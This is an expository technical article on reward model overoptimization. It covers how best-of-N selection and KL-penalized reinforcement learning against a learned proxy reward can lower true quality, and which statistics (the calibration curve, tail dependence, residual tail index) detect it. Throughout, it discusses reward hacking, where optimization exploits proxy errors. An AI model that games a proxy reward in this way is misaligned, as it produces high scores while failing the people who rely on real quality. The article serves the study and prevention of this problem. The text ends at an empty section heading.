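# Estimating whether proxy reward and true quality stay coupled at the extremes

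## What is being measured when outputs have both a proxy score and a gold score?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how good people would judge the answer to be. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers use the network's scores instead and optimize language models to produce answers that score highly. The network's errors can be harmless on ordinary answers but can still do damage, because optimization selects the highest-scoring answers, which are rare in the network's training data.

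Researchers can study statistically whether very high scores still go with high quality by using a set of answers that two graders have scored. The proxy score, S, comes from the grader that developers optimize against, usually a learned reward model. The gold score, R, counts as true quality in the comparison. It may come from people, a checker such as a set of unit tests, or a much stronger model. When the gold score falls while the proxy score is still rising, researchers call this overoptimization.

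### Where the proxy score comes from and how developers optimize it

The standard recipe for language models goes back to work at OpenAI on summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then trained a network to score both, with the loss

loss = −log σ(S_preferred − S_other),

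where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

The larger reward model in "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with human labelers about news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). It was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher in 62.6% of cases, while human judges preferred it in 76.4%. Such a bias hardly matters until outputs are optimized for high scores.

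The simplest such search is best-of-N, which draws N answers to a prompt, scores each with the proxy, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that could browse the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. But best-of-N is subject to what *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes as the winner's curse. The highest proxy score tends to belong to an answer that the proxy overrates, just as the highest bid in an auction tends to come from a bidder who overestimated the item.

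Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights of the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers rarely maximize the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

S − c · log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_old is the probability under the starting model, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this objective as the typical one.

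### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

The average of that logarithm over many answers from the optimized model is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, the logarithm is the natural log of how many times more likely the optimized model was to produce it than the starting model. The KL divergence is measured in nats. It is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. If the optimized model simply discards every answer outside a subset that the starting model produces with probability q, the KL divergence is −log q, so keeping only the best tenth of answers gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats.

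Best-of-N is a little looser than keeping the top 1/N, since the winner of ten draws sometimes falls outside the top tenth. To get the exact figure, replace each proxy score by its quantile u, the fraction of the starting model's answers that score lower. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below a given u with probability u^N, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over winners is log N + (N−1)·E[log u], and for winners E[log u] is −1/N. Hence

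KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

This gives 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 for N = 1000. Each tenfold increase in N beyond that adds only about 2.3 nats. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats by reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N needs about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach 10 nats.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which was treated for years as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, which can never move more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, from where it started, while the formula grows without limit. The discrepancy arises because the derivation above assumes that scores never tie, and repeated outputs do tie. The formula is close when the N draws are unlikely to include the same answer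 twice, which usually holds for long free-form text but can fail badly for one-word answers. When repeats are common, it is safer to report N itself as the amount of optimization.

### The synthetic-gold experiment

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen overoptimization with human graders. They trained several models under penalties of different strength and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavy optimization human preference dropped well below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human judgment. Each point on a curve of human preference against optimization requires a new round of human labels, and fitting the curve takes many points.

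In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and this gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They used 100,000 of these comparisons, with a tenth held back for validation, to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score at every stage, which only required running the gold model.

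They plotted the gold score against d = √KL, setting the starting model's average to 0. Two simple curves fitted:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the rate of early improvement and β governs the later decline. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. A proxy whose gold score peaks at N = 10 would therefore lose the whole gain by about N = 740. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The best-of-N form was chosen using data up to N = 1000, and it still fit when the experiment was later extended to N = 60,000.

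Larger proxies had smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same effect, so KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods, though it works well within each method. In this setup, the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early and did not change the gold score at any given KL, though this result may be sensitive to training settings.

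The synthetic gold model and the proxy models here came from the same GPT-3 family, so their errors may overlap in ways that a model's errors and a person's would not. Collecting more synthetic labels would not fix this. Comparing proxy scores with gold scores also doesn't show how far the gold model is from what people actually want.

The design has still become standard. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt it with open models, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, and found that scoring answers conservatively with five proxies removed the decline in gold score for best-of-N. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the training data up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew very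 slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same rise and fall also occurs without a separate learned reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it for methods that train directly on preferences, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rewards based on written grading criteria when the prompts differ from those in training.

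### The shape of the data

These experiments sample K candidate answers to each of P prompts and give each answer a proxy score and a gold score, which yields n = P × K scored outputs. The K candidates for one prompt form its candidate pool. Coste and colleagues scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. Pools are often smaller when the gold score is the correctness of a mathematical answer. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) used 256 answers to each of 500 problems, as well as public data with only 32 answers per prompt.

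A single pool of K answers is enough to estimate best-of-N for every N up to K, because one can average over all subsets of size N instead of rerunning best-of-N for each N. The answer with proxy rank j, counted from the bottom, has the highest proxy score in a fraction C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N) of these subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the proxy scores within a prompt, so doubling every score, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change which output wins. Ranks can therefore replace the raw scores. Dividing a rank by K + 1 turns it into a quantile between 0 and 1. (The extra 1 keeps the top output's quantile below 1, where some formulas fail.) Doing this for both graders gives each output a pair (u, v), its proxy quantile and its gold quantile.

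The joint distribution of such pairs is a copula. It fully describes how the two graders' rankings are related but leaves out the scale of their scores. The pairs fill the unit square evenly if the graders are unrelated and lie on the diagonal if they agree perfectly. Because a fall in gold rank may reflect either a trivial or a disastrous loss of quality, it is worth keeping the gold scores in their own units alongside the copula.

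Here is an invented pool of eight. The last column gives the gold ranks in a second invented pool, with the same proxy ranks.

| Output | Proxy score S | Gold score R | Proxy rank | Gold rank | (u, v) | Gold rank, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | (0.11, 0.11) | 5 |
| B | −1.4 | 2.9 | 2 | 2 | (0.22, 0.22) | 1 |
| C | −0.6 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | (0.33, 0.33) | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 5.1 | 4 | 5 | (0.44, 0.56) | 3 |
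| E | 0.5 | 5.8 | 5 | 6 | (0.56, 0.67) | 4 |
| F | 1.3 | 6.6 | 6 | 7 | (0.67, 0.78) | 6 |
| G | 2.2 | 7.4 | 7 | 8 | (0.78, 0.89) | 7 |
| H | 4.8 | 4.2 | 8 | 4 | (0.89, 0.44) | 8 |

### Why an average correlation is a poor guide to selection

Spearman's rank correlation, the usual summary of how well two rankings agree, is 0.76 in both pools. Best-of-8 also selects output H in both, but H has gold rank 4 in the first pool and gold rank 8, the best possible, in the second. The winner's average gold rank is the same in both pools at N = 1 (4.5) and N = 2 (5.64). In the first pool, it then rises to 5.86 at N = 3 but falls to 4 by N = 8, a small example of overoptimization. In the second, it rises to 6.57 at N = 3 and continues up to 8 at N = 8.

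The two pools match exactly at N = 2 because an answer's chance of winning a best-of-2 draw rises linearly with its proxy rank, and Spearman's correlation also weights ranks linearly. Spearman's correlation therefore in effect measures best-of-2 selection. At larger N, more of the weight falls on the answers with the highest proxy ranks.

As N grows, the highest-scoring of N draws quickly moves into the top of the proxy score distribution. A single draw lands above the 99th percentile with probability 0.01, so the highest-scoring of N draws does so with probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is about 10% for N = 10, about 47% for N = 64, and nearly 100% for N = 1000.

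Suppose a proxy ranks a very large pool perfectly, except that its top 1% are really the worst answers. Its Spearman correlation with the gold score is still 0.94. Best-of-10 does well, with an average gold quantile of 0.82. Best-of-64 averages 0.52, barely better than a random pick, and best-of-1000 almost always returns one of the worst answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry in *Chasing the Tail* when they calculated results for the KL-penalized optimum. A proxy that misorders the best answers looks acceptable at small KL but collapses at large KL, while one that orders only the top 10% correctly comes close to the ideal curve at moderate KL.

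Real proxies may be less flawed than this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a positive but weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained on it, with similar accuracies leading to different outcomes. By contrast, Gui and colleagues found that average ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure confined to the top of the ranking at predicting where limiting N would help. So a high correlation is some evidence that selection is safe, but it cannot rule out a defect in the corner of the copula where u is close to 1. That corner needs a separate measure, and tail dependence coefficients are the classical candidates.

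## Which number describes coupling at the extremes?

### Counting outputs that are extreme on both scores

The classical measures start from a proportion. Take the outputs whose proxy quantile exceeds a threshold u, and find the fraction whose gold quantile exceeds u as well. With U for an output's proxy quantile and V for its gold quantile, this fraction is the finite-level tail dependence,

χ(u) = P(V > u | U > u) = (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u),

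where χ is the Greek letter chi and C(u, u) is the probability that neither quantile exceeds u. At u = 0.99, χ(u) is the share of the top 1% by proxy score that is also in the top 1% by gold score. It equals 1 at every threshold if the graders agree perfectly, and 1 − u if they are unrelated. The two invented pools of eight had the same Spearman correlation, but χ separates them. Outputs G and H have the two highest proxy scores in both pools. Only G is among the two best by gold score in the first pool, while both are in the second, so χ is 0.5 in one and 1 in the other.

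The tail dependence coefficient removes the choice of threshold by taking the limit,

λ = lim χ(u) as u approaches 1.

The tail-dependence coefficient, λ, shows whether some fixed share of the outputs the proxy scores highest remains exceptional in true quality however strict the threshold becomes. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, trace the definition to work by Sibuya in 1960 and note that λ depends only on the copula. Statisticians call a pair of variables asymptotically dependent if λ is above 0 and asymptotically independent if λ is 0.

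Some published values of χ(u) use a different formula from the one above. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012), a review, uses 2 − log C(u, u) / log u, which is exactly 0 for unrelated graders and negative when joint extremes are rarer than chance. Both versions have the same limit, but they can differ noticeably at moderate thresholds.

### When lambda is zero

Asymptotically independent scores can still be strongly correlated. Sibuya showed that if two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), λ is 0 for every correlation ρ below 1. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Tail-Dependence Coefficient* (Ferreira, 2013) explains that extreme events tend to occur independently far enough into the tail, no matter how high the correlation.

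An example with ρ = 0.8 shows why. The gold score can be written as R = 0.8·S + 0.6·Z, where Z is standard normal noise independent of the proxy score S. Outputs with proxy score s therefore have an average gold score of 0.8s. For an output's gold score to reach s too, Z must be at least s/3, and the probability of that falls as s increases.

Since λ is 0 for ρ = 0.8 and for ρ = 0.1 alike, it cannot tell a good proxy from a poor one in this family. Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, introduced the number that can. Their residual tail index η (eta) describes how quickly joint extremes become rare:

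P(U > u and V > u) ≈ L · (1 − u)^(1/η),

where L may vary with u, but more slowly than any power of 1 − u. Unrelated graders have a joint probability of (1 − u)², which gives η = 1/2. Graders that keep a fixed share of their extremes in common have η = 1. Values below 1/2 mean that joint extremes are rarer than chance. De Carvalho and Ramos call η the "coefficient of tail dependence", a name that invites confusion with λ.

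Coles, Heffernan and Tawn put the same information on a scale that resembles a correlation in 1999, as de Carvalho and Ramos recount. Their companion measure, chi-bar, is

χ̄ = lim [2 log(1 − u) / log P(U > u and V > u)] − 1 = 2η − 1.

It answers how strong the association is among pairs whose joint extremes eventually vanish. It runs from −1 to 1, is 0 for unrelated graders, and for a normal pair is simply ρ. A normal pair with ρ = 0.8 thus has λ = 0, χ̄ = 0.8 and η = 0.9. Calculating the joint probabilities for this pair gives:

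| Threshold u | χ(u), unrelated graders | χ(u), normal pair with ρ = 0.8 | χ̄ before taking the limit, same normal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

So χ(u) does go to 0, but slowly. Among the top one in a thousand outputs by proxy score, 26% are also in the gold top one in a thousand, 260 times the rate for unrelated graders. Far out in the tail, each tenfold cut in the share of outputs above the threshold reduces χ(u) by only about 23%. Anyone who used χ(0.999) as an estimate of λ would wrongly report permanent coupling. The finite-level χ̄ is also still well short of its limit.

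Poon, Rockinger and Tawn (2001), in *New Extreme-Value Dependence Measures and Finance Applications*, recommend checking χ̄ before λ. If χ̄ is clearly below 1, then λ is 0 and χ̄ describes the strength of the association. λ is worth estimating only if χ̄ could be 1. Using daily returns on five stock indices over 31 years, they ruled out χ̄ = 1 in 69 of 84 comparisons. In most of those, large moves in two markets went together but the very largest did not coincide. They treated the days as independent, which makes their margins of error too small, so they may have ruled out χ̄ = 1 too often. Still, λ = 0 is common enough in real data that reporting λ alone can discard most of the information about coupling at the extremes.

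### Average quality along the proxy ranking

χ(u), λ and η depend only on whether an output clears two thresholds. An output that misses the gold threshold counts the same whether it is nearly excellent or useless. For someone who runs best-of-N and has to live with the winner, that difference is most of what matters.

The calibration curve keeps it:

Q(u) = E[R | U = u],

the mean gold score of outputs at proxy quantile u. It answers how good the outputs at a given place in the proxy ranking are, in the gold score's own units. With several prompts, one computes quantiles within each prompt and averages the curves.

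Q determines the result of best-of-N completely. The winner's proxy quantile has density N·u^(N−1), as in the derivation of the KL formula, and a winner at quantile u has an average gold score of Q(u). Averaging Q over that density gives the winner's mean gold score,

W(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The idea comes from Khalaf and colleagues, who averaged the gold score over this density, the Beta(N, 1) distribution. The single curve Q(u) therefore gives W(N) for every N. If the proxy ranks perfectly and the gold score is itself a quantile, then Q(u) = u and W(N) = N/(N + 1), the expected highest of N random quantiles.

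The tail excess condenses the upper end of Q into one number. For a threshold t, it is

T(t) = (average of Q(u) over u from t to 1) − μ,

where μ is the mean gold score of all outputs. It answers whether an output from the top 1 − t of the proxy ranking is better on average than a random one. Rearranging the integral for W(N) shows how the two are related. For N of at least 2, the gain W(N) − μ is a weighted average of T(t) over all thresholds, with weights N(N−1)·t^(N−2)·(1−t). The average threshold under these weights is (N−1)/(N+1), or 0.82 for N = 10 and 0.98 for N = 100. If T(t) is positive at every threshold, best-of-N therefore beats a random pick at every N.

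A positive tail excess does not show that quality is still rising. Suppose the mean gold score is 0.5 and Q climbs to 0.9 before falling to 0.7 at the top. The tail excess is positive throughout, but a user who raises N far enough will lose quality. A negative tail excess indicates that the top of the ranking is worse than average, and overoptimization can begin well before that.

### What one more sample buys

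To find where the decline begins, one needs the gain from raising N by one. Gui and colleagues derive it by following the extra draw. The draw changes nothing unless it beats the current winner. If it does, the expected gold score changes by however much Q changes between the old winner's quantile and the new one. The jump crosses a given level u if all N earlier draws lie below u and the new one lies above, which has probability u^N·(1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q, each weighted by the chance of crossing it, gives

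W(N + 1) − W(N) = ∫ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q over a tiny step at u. The weight peaks at u = N/(N + 1), close to 1 − 1/N, and its width is roughly 1/N. The eleventh sample is thus worth drawing if Q is rising around the 91st percentile, and the hundred-and-first if it is rising around the 99th.

Gui and colleagues use the same formula to prove that the best-of-N curve can turn down only if Q turns down. If Q never falls, nothing in the integral is negative, so an extra sample cannot lower the expected gold score. More generally, the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-N curve also has at most one peak. Raising N shifts weight from the rising part of Q to the falling part, so once an extra sample stops helping, no later one will help.

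The converse is false because averaging can smooth away a dip in the middle of Q. But if Q is still falling as u reaches 1, W(N) must eventually fall too. Whether this happens with real proxies depends largely on how heavy-tailed their errors are.

The result also holds exactly for a finite pool, with ranks in place of quantiles. In the first invented pool, gold rank rises from output A to output G and drops at H, so the best-of-N curve can turn only once, and it does so after N = 3. Sampling noise can add spurious turns to a measured Q, but every downturn in the measured best-of-N curve has a matching fall in the measured Q.

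This conflicts with a stronger claim by Khalaf and colleagues, who state as a theorem that for any bounded, non-negative gold score, the expected gold score under best-of-N is either monotonic in N or has exactly one turning point. The theorem fails when Q is 1 between the 90th and 99th percentiles and in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. W(N) then climbs to 0.71 at N = 25, drops to 0.06 at N = 500, and approaches 1 by N = 100,000. It is reasonable to expect a single peak from a proxy that is good in the bulk and bad at the top, but this has to be checked against Q.

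### Two proxies that lambda puts in the wrong order

For the normal pair, λ is 0. Since R is ρ·S plus noise unrelated to S, choosing the highest proxy score leaves the average noise at 0. The winner's mean gold score is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. For ρ = 0.8, this is 1.23 standard deviations above average at N = 10, 2.01 at N = 100 and 2.59 at N = 1000. The gains shrink, but the mean gold score keeps rising without limit. At every N, selecting on the proxy yields 80% of the gain from selecting on the gold score itself.

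A proxy can have λ = 0.3 and χ̄ = 1. In one constructed example, among the top 1% by proxy score, 30% of outputs have a gold quantile equal to their proxy quantile, and the other 70% are the worst outputs in the distribution. The proxy puts the remaining 99% in the correct order. At every threshold from 0.99 upward, exactly 30% of the outputs above the proxy threshold are also above the gold threshold, which gives these values of λ and χ̄.

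On both classical measures, this proxy is more tightly coupled to quality than the normal one. Yet the winner's average gold quantile peaks at 0.85 around N = 12 and falls to 0.55 by N = 100. From about N = 125, the winner is worse than a random pick, and at N = 1000 its average gold quantile is 0.30. The problem is directly visible in Q, which falls from nearly 1 just below the 99th percentile to 0.30 just above it.

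Part of the problem is that χ(u) is symmetric in the proxy and gold scores, but best-of-N selects only on the proxy score. If we swap the two graders in this example, λ is still 0.3. The worst mistakes are then excellent outputs that the new proxy ranks at the bottom, so best-of-N never selects them. Every output in the new proxy's top 1% has a gold quantile of at least 0.98, and best-of-1000 gives an average gold quantile of 0.99.

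λ is not quite worthless for this purpose. A share λ of the most extreme outputs has gold quantiles near 1, so the winner's average gold quantile cannot settle below λ as N grows. A coefficient above 0.5 therefore rules out a final result worse than random in average gold rank. It rules out nothing about the average gold score, which a few disastrous outputs can drag down. At λ = 0 there isn't even that much: normal pairs with positive, zero and negative correlation all have λ = 0, and selection helps in the first case, does nothing in the second and harms in the third.

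Q and the tail excess should therefore be the basis for deciding whether to optimize further. χ(u) and η are also useful, but for checking whether the proxy still finds the very best outputs and for comparing gold graders with unrelated scales.

### Matching the measure to the gold score

The quantile-based measures all assume that the gold score can identify a top 1%, but many gold scores cannot. If a checker marks 40% of answers correct, those answers all tie for best, so there is no distinct top 1%. Q still works in this case, because it becomes the probability that an answer at proxy quantile u is correct. Gui and colleagues show that the odds of correctness at a given proxy score equal the overall odds times a likelihood ratio, which is the density of that score among correct answers divided by its density among wrong ones. If 40% of answers are correct and some high score is half as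 common among correct answers as among wrong ones, only 25% of the answers with that score are correct.

Grades on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, can make χ(u) misleading because many outputs tie and software returns a value anyway. Suppose 30% of outputs receive a 5, including the entire top 1% by proxy score. No proxy could do better at the top on that scale, but breaking the ties at random gives χ(0.99) of about 0.03. Heffernan, Stephenson and Southworth warn in *chi*, the documentation for an R function, that their code ranks tied values by their order in the data. The same data would therefore give χ(0.99) = 1 if the rows were sorted by rising proxy score, and 0 if they were sorted by falling proxy score.

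| Gold score | Q(u) and tail excess | χ(u) and λ | η and χ̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, such as the score of a larger reward model | Suitable, and the main guide to best-of-N | Suitable for the share of top proxy outputs that are also top by gold score | Suitable, especially when χ(u) keeps falling as u rises |
| Binary, such as passing unit tests | Suitable; Q(u) is the share of correct outputs | Unsuitable; all correct outputs tie | Unsuitable |
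| Coarsely graded, such as 1 to 5 | Suitable if averaging the grades makes sense; otherwise use the share of outputs at or above a chosen grade | Unsuitable above the quantile where the top grade begins; tie-breaking decides the value | Unsuitable; the top grade hides the tail |

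## When does an extreme proxy score stop predicting quality?

Whether the calibration curve Q turns down near the top depends on the proxy's errors. We can write the proxy score as

S = R + X,

where X is the error. This assumes nothing yet, because X is simply S − R. The assumptions concern how large errors get and how they relate to quality. The simplest assumption is independence: excellent and terrible outputs have the same chance of any given error.

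If quality and error are also normally distributed, score and quality are a normal pair like the earlier one with ρ = 0.8, and average quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues show that its value at proxy score s is

E[R | S = s] = E[R] + (s − E[R] − E[X]) · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(X)).

When quality and error have equal variances, each extra point of proxy score reflects, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of error, so a high score taken at face value overstates quality.

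The technical post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that if error is independent of true quality, outputs above any proxy threshold t are at least as good on average as a random output, whatever the shape of the error distribution. For outputs with a given error x, requiring S > t means requiring R > t − x, which cannot lower their average quality. The tail excess is therefore never negative, so best-of-N never does worse on average than a random pick. It can still lose most of what it had gained at a smaller N.

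### Two theorems about very high thresholds

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens to the average quality of outputs with S ≥ t as t grows, with error independent of quality. They proved that it rises without limit if quality has a finite mean and no upper bound, and if

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0.

Normally distributed errors meet this condition. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 2 is about a seventh as likely as an error above 1, and an error above 6 is about 1/290 as likely as one above 5. Very large errors become so rare that a very high score is more likely to come from high quality than from a large error.

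Their other theorem describes the opposite outcome, in which average quality returns to its overall mean. It requires the error to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. Lognormal and Pareto errors qualify. Quality must also have a much lighter tail than the error, so that t^p · P(R > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p above 1. The proof uses the flatness of heavy tails. An output of ordinary quality r needs an error above t − r to pass the threshold t. For large t, this is almost exactly as likely as an error above t, so passing the threshold gives almost no information about the output's quality.

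Some light-tailed errors are covered by neither theorem. The Laplace distribution is light-tailed, with exponential tails on both sides, but P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) stays at e^(−1/b), where b is its scale. If quality is standard normal and b = 1, the average quality of the highest-scoring outputs levels off at one standard deviation above the mean.

Kwa and colleagues also showed that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when proxy scores are heavy-tailed. A model can raise the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, which adds about c or more to its average score, while its KL divergence from the starting model approaches zero as t grows. It can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying almost identical to the starting model. If quality is light-tailed, average quality hardly changes.

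*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs, instead of their average quality. With normal errors, this correlation fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors, it can become negative. This fits the second theorem, because if average quality must fall back to its mean, higher scores must at some point go with lower quality.

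All these results depend on the scale of the scores. Exponentiating normally distributed proxy scores would give them a heavy tail without changing any best-of-N winner. "Heavy-tailed error" is therefore a meaningful diagnosis only on a scale where the proxy score is the sum of quality and error.

### Quality and error as rival explanations

Many gold scores have a maximum, so quality cannot rise without limit. For bounded quality with independent error, Gui and colleagues prove that there are three possible outcomes. Their argument treats quality and error as rival explanations for a high score. If an output's quality is one point higher, it needs one point less error to reach the same score. How much more likely this makes it depends on the slope

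ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p(t),

where p is the density of the error. Near a high score s, each extra point of quality multiplies the likelihood by about e^ψ(s).

For normal errors with standard deviation σ, ψ(t) = t/σ², which grows without limit. Eventually only the best possible quality is a credible explanation for the score, so Q rises to the maximum. For Laplace errors, ψ stays at 1/b. Each quality level r keeps a weight proportional to its original frequency times e^(r/b), so Q levels off above the mean but below the maximum. For Student-t errors, which have power-law tails, ψ(t) is roughly (ν + 1)/t, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails). This goes to 0, so an extreme score no longer makes any quality level more likely than it was originally, and Q returns to the mean.

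Suppose half of all answers are correct, with R = 1 for correct and R = 0 for wrong, and every error distribution has scale 1. An answer's chance of being correct is then:

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

At a score of 2, the three proxies look similar, and the one with Student-t errors does slightly better than the one with Laplace errors. The differences between them become clear only at much higher scores.

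For Student-t errors, the best N depends mainly on the degrees of freedom, ν. In the same setting, with half the answers correct and error scales of 1 and 3, Gui and colleagues calculated that best-of-N peaks at N = 5 for ν = 1, N = 11 for ν = 3 and N = 22 to 24 for ν = 5. The slope ψ rises until the error reaches σ√ν, where σ is now the scale of the Student-t error, then falls, so Q turns down near that point. The share of errors beyond it is 25%, 9.1% and 3.8% for these values of ν, whatever the scale. Since an extra sample helps only if Q is rising near quantile 1 − 1/N, this suggests peaks near N = 4, 11 and 26, close to the exact values.

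The scale matters more when errors are small compared with the differences in quality. In simulations with uniformly distributed quality and 2.5 degrees of freedom, a better proxy delayed and reduced the decline in quality but did not prevent it. As the correlation between score and quality rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the peak moved from N = 12 to N = 32, and the loss by N = 512 fell from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

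Quality can return to its mean very slowly. The remaining gain shrinks like N^(−1/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom. At N = 512, this factor is still 0.81 for 30 degrees of freedom, compared with 0.08 for 2.5. In the simulations with 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. The fall can also come late when the errors are normal with a small heavy-tailed component mixed in, but it still comes, because even a very rare component eventually produces nearly all of the highest scores.

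If the error is log-concave, meaning that ψ never decreases, then Q never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. Normal and Laplace errors are log-concave, but light tails alone do not guarantee log-concavity. Gui and colleagues prove that for every error that is not log-concave, some distribution with just two quality levels makes Q fall somewhere.

### Wider errors for worse outputs

A learned reward model may well be less reliable on strange, bad answers than on ordinary good ones. Even normal errors can then drive selection below random. Suppose outputs of quality r have normal errors with standard deviation σ(r). The log-likelihood of a score s is, up to a constant,

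−(s − r)² / (2σ(r)²) − log σ(r).

When s is large, the s² term dominates, and it depends on quality only through σ(r). An extreme score therefore most likely comes from the quality level with the widest spread of errors. Gui and colleagues prove that Q converges to that level if it is unique. If that level is the worst one, best-of-N ends up selecting the worst outputs.

For example, suppose the proxy's errors are normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 for good answers (R = 1) and 1.5 for bad answers (R = 0). A good answer is then 2.2 times as likely as a bad one to score 2, but a bad answer is 7.7 times as likely as a good one to score 5.

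Gui and colleagues simulated this with quality spread uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73 and with proxy errors about seven times as wide for the worst outputs as for the best. When the correlation between proxy and quality was 0.5, mean quality peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94 by N = 512. Since no output is better than 1.73, mean quality at N = 512 must have been below 0, the average for outputs chosen at random. At a correlation of 0.8, mean quality still fell after N = 32, even though the proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.828. When they instead made errors widest for the best outputs, mean quality was still rising at N = 512.

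Extreme proxy scores can stop predicting quality even when errors average zero at every quality level. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all extreme scores then come from outputs in that range. As the score rises, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because outputs with quality near 1 need the least error to reach a high score. The counterexample still works because quality stays ordinary however high the score.

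*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example in which errors average zero at every quality level, but the average quality of the highest-scoring outputs falls without limit. It leaves as an exercise whether this can also happen when the variance of the errors is bounded. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives such a case, with the same error variance at every quality level. One way to build such a case is to give very bad outputs an enormous positive error on very rare occasions and a tiny negative error otherwise, making the enormous error larger and rarer as the outputs get worse.

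Dependence between quality and error is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and studies two cases. In one, quality and error are jointly normal. If the proxy is positively correlated with quality overall, average quality still rises without limit as the score increases, although score and quality become uncorrelated among the selected outputs. Average quality is a linear function of the score, so this case cannot produce the rise and then fall in quality seen in overoptimization.

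In the other case, quality has an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and errors are heavy-tailed overall but much wider for worse outputs. Average quality then falls toward 0 as the proxy score rises. If the heavy-tailed errors were independent of quality, average quality would return only to its overall mean.

### The contest between correct and wrong answers

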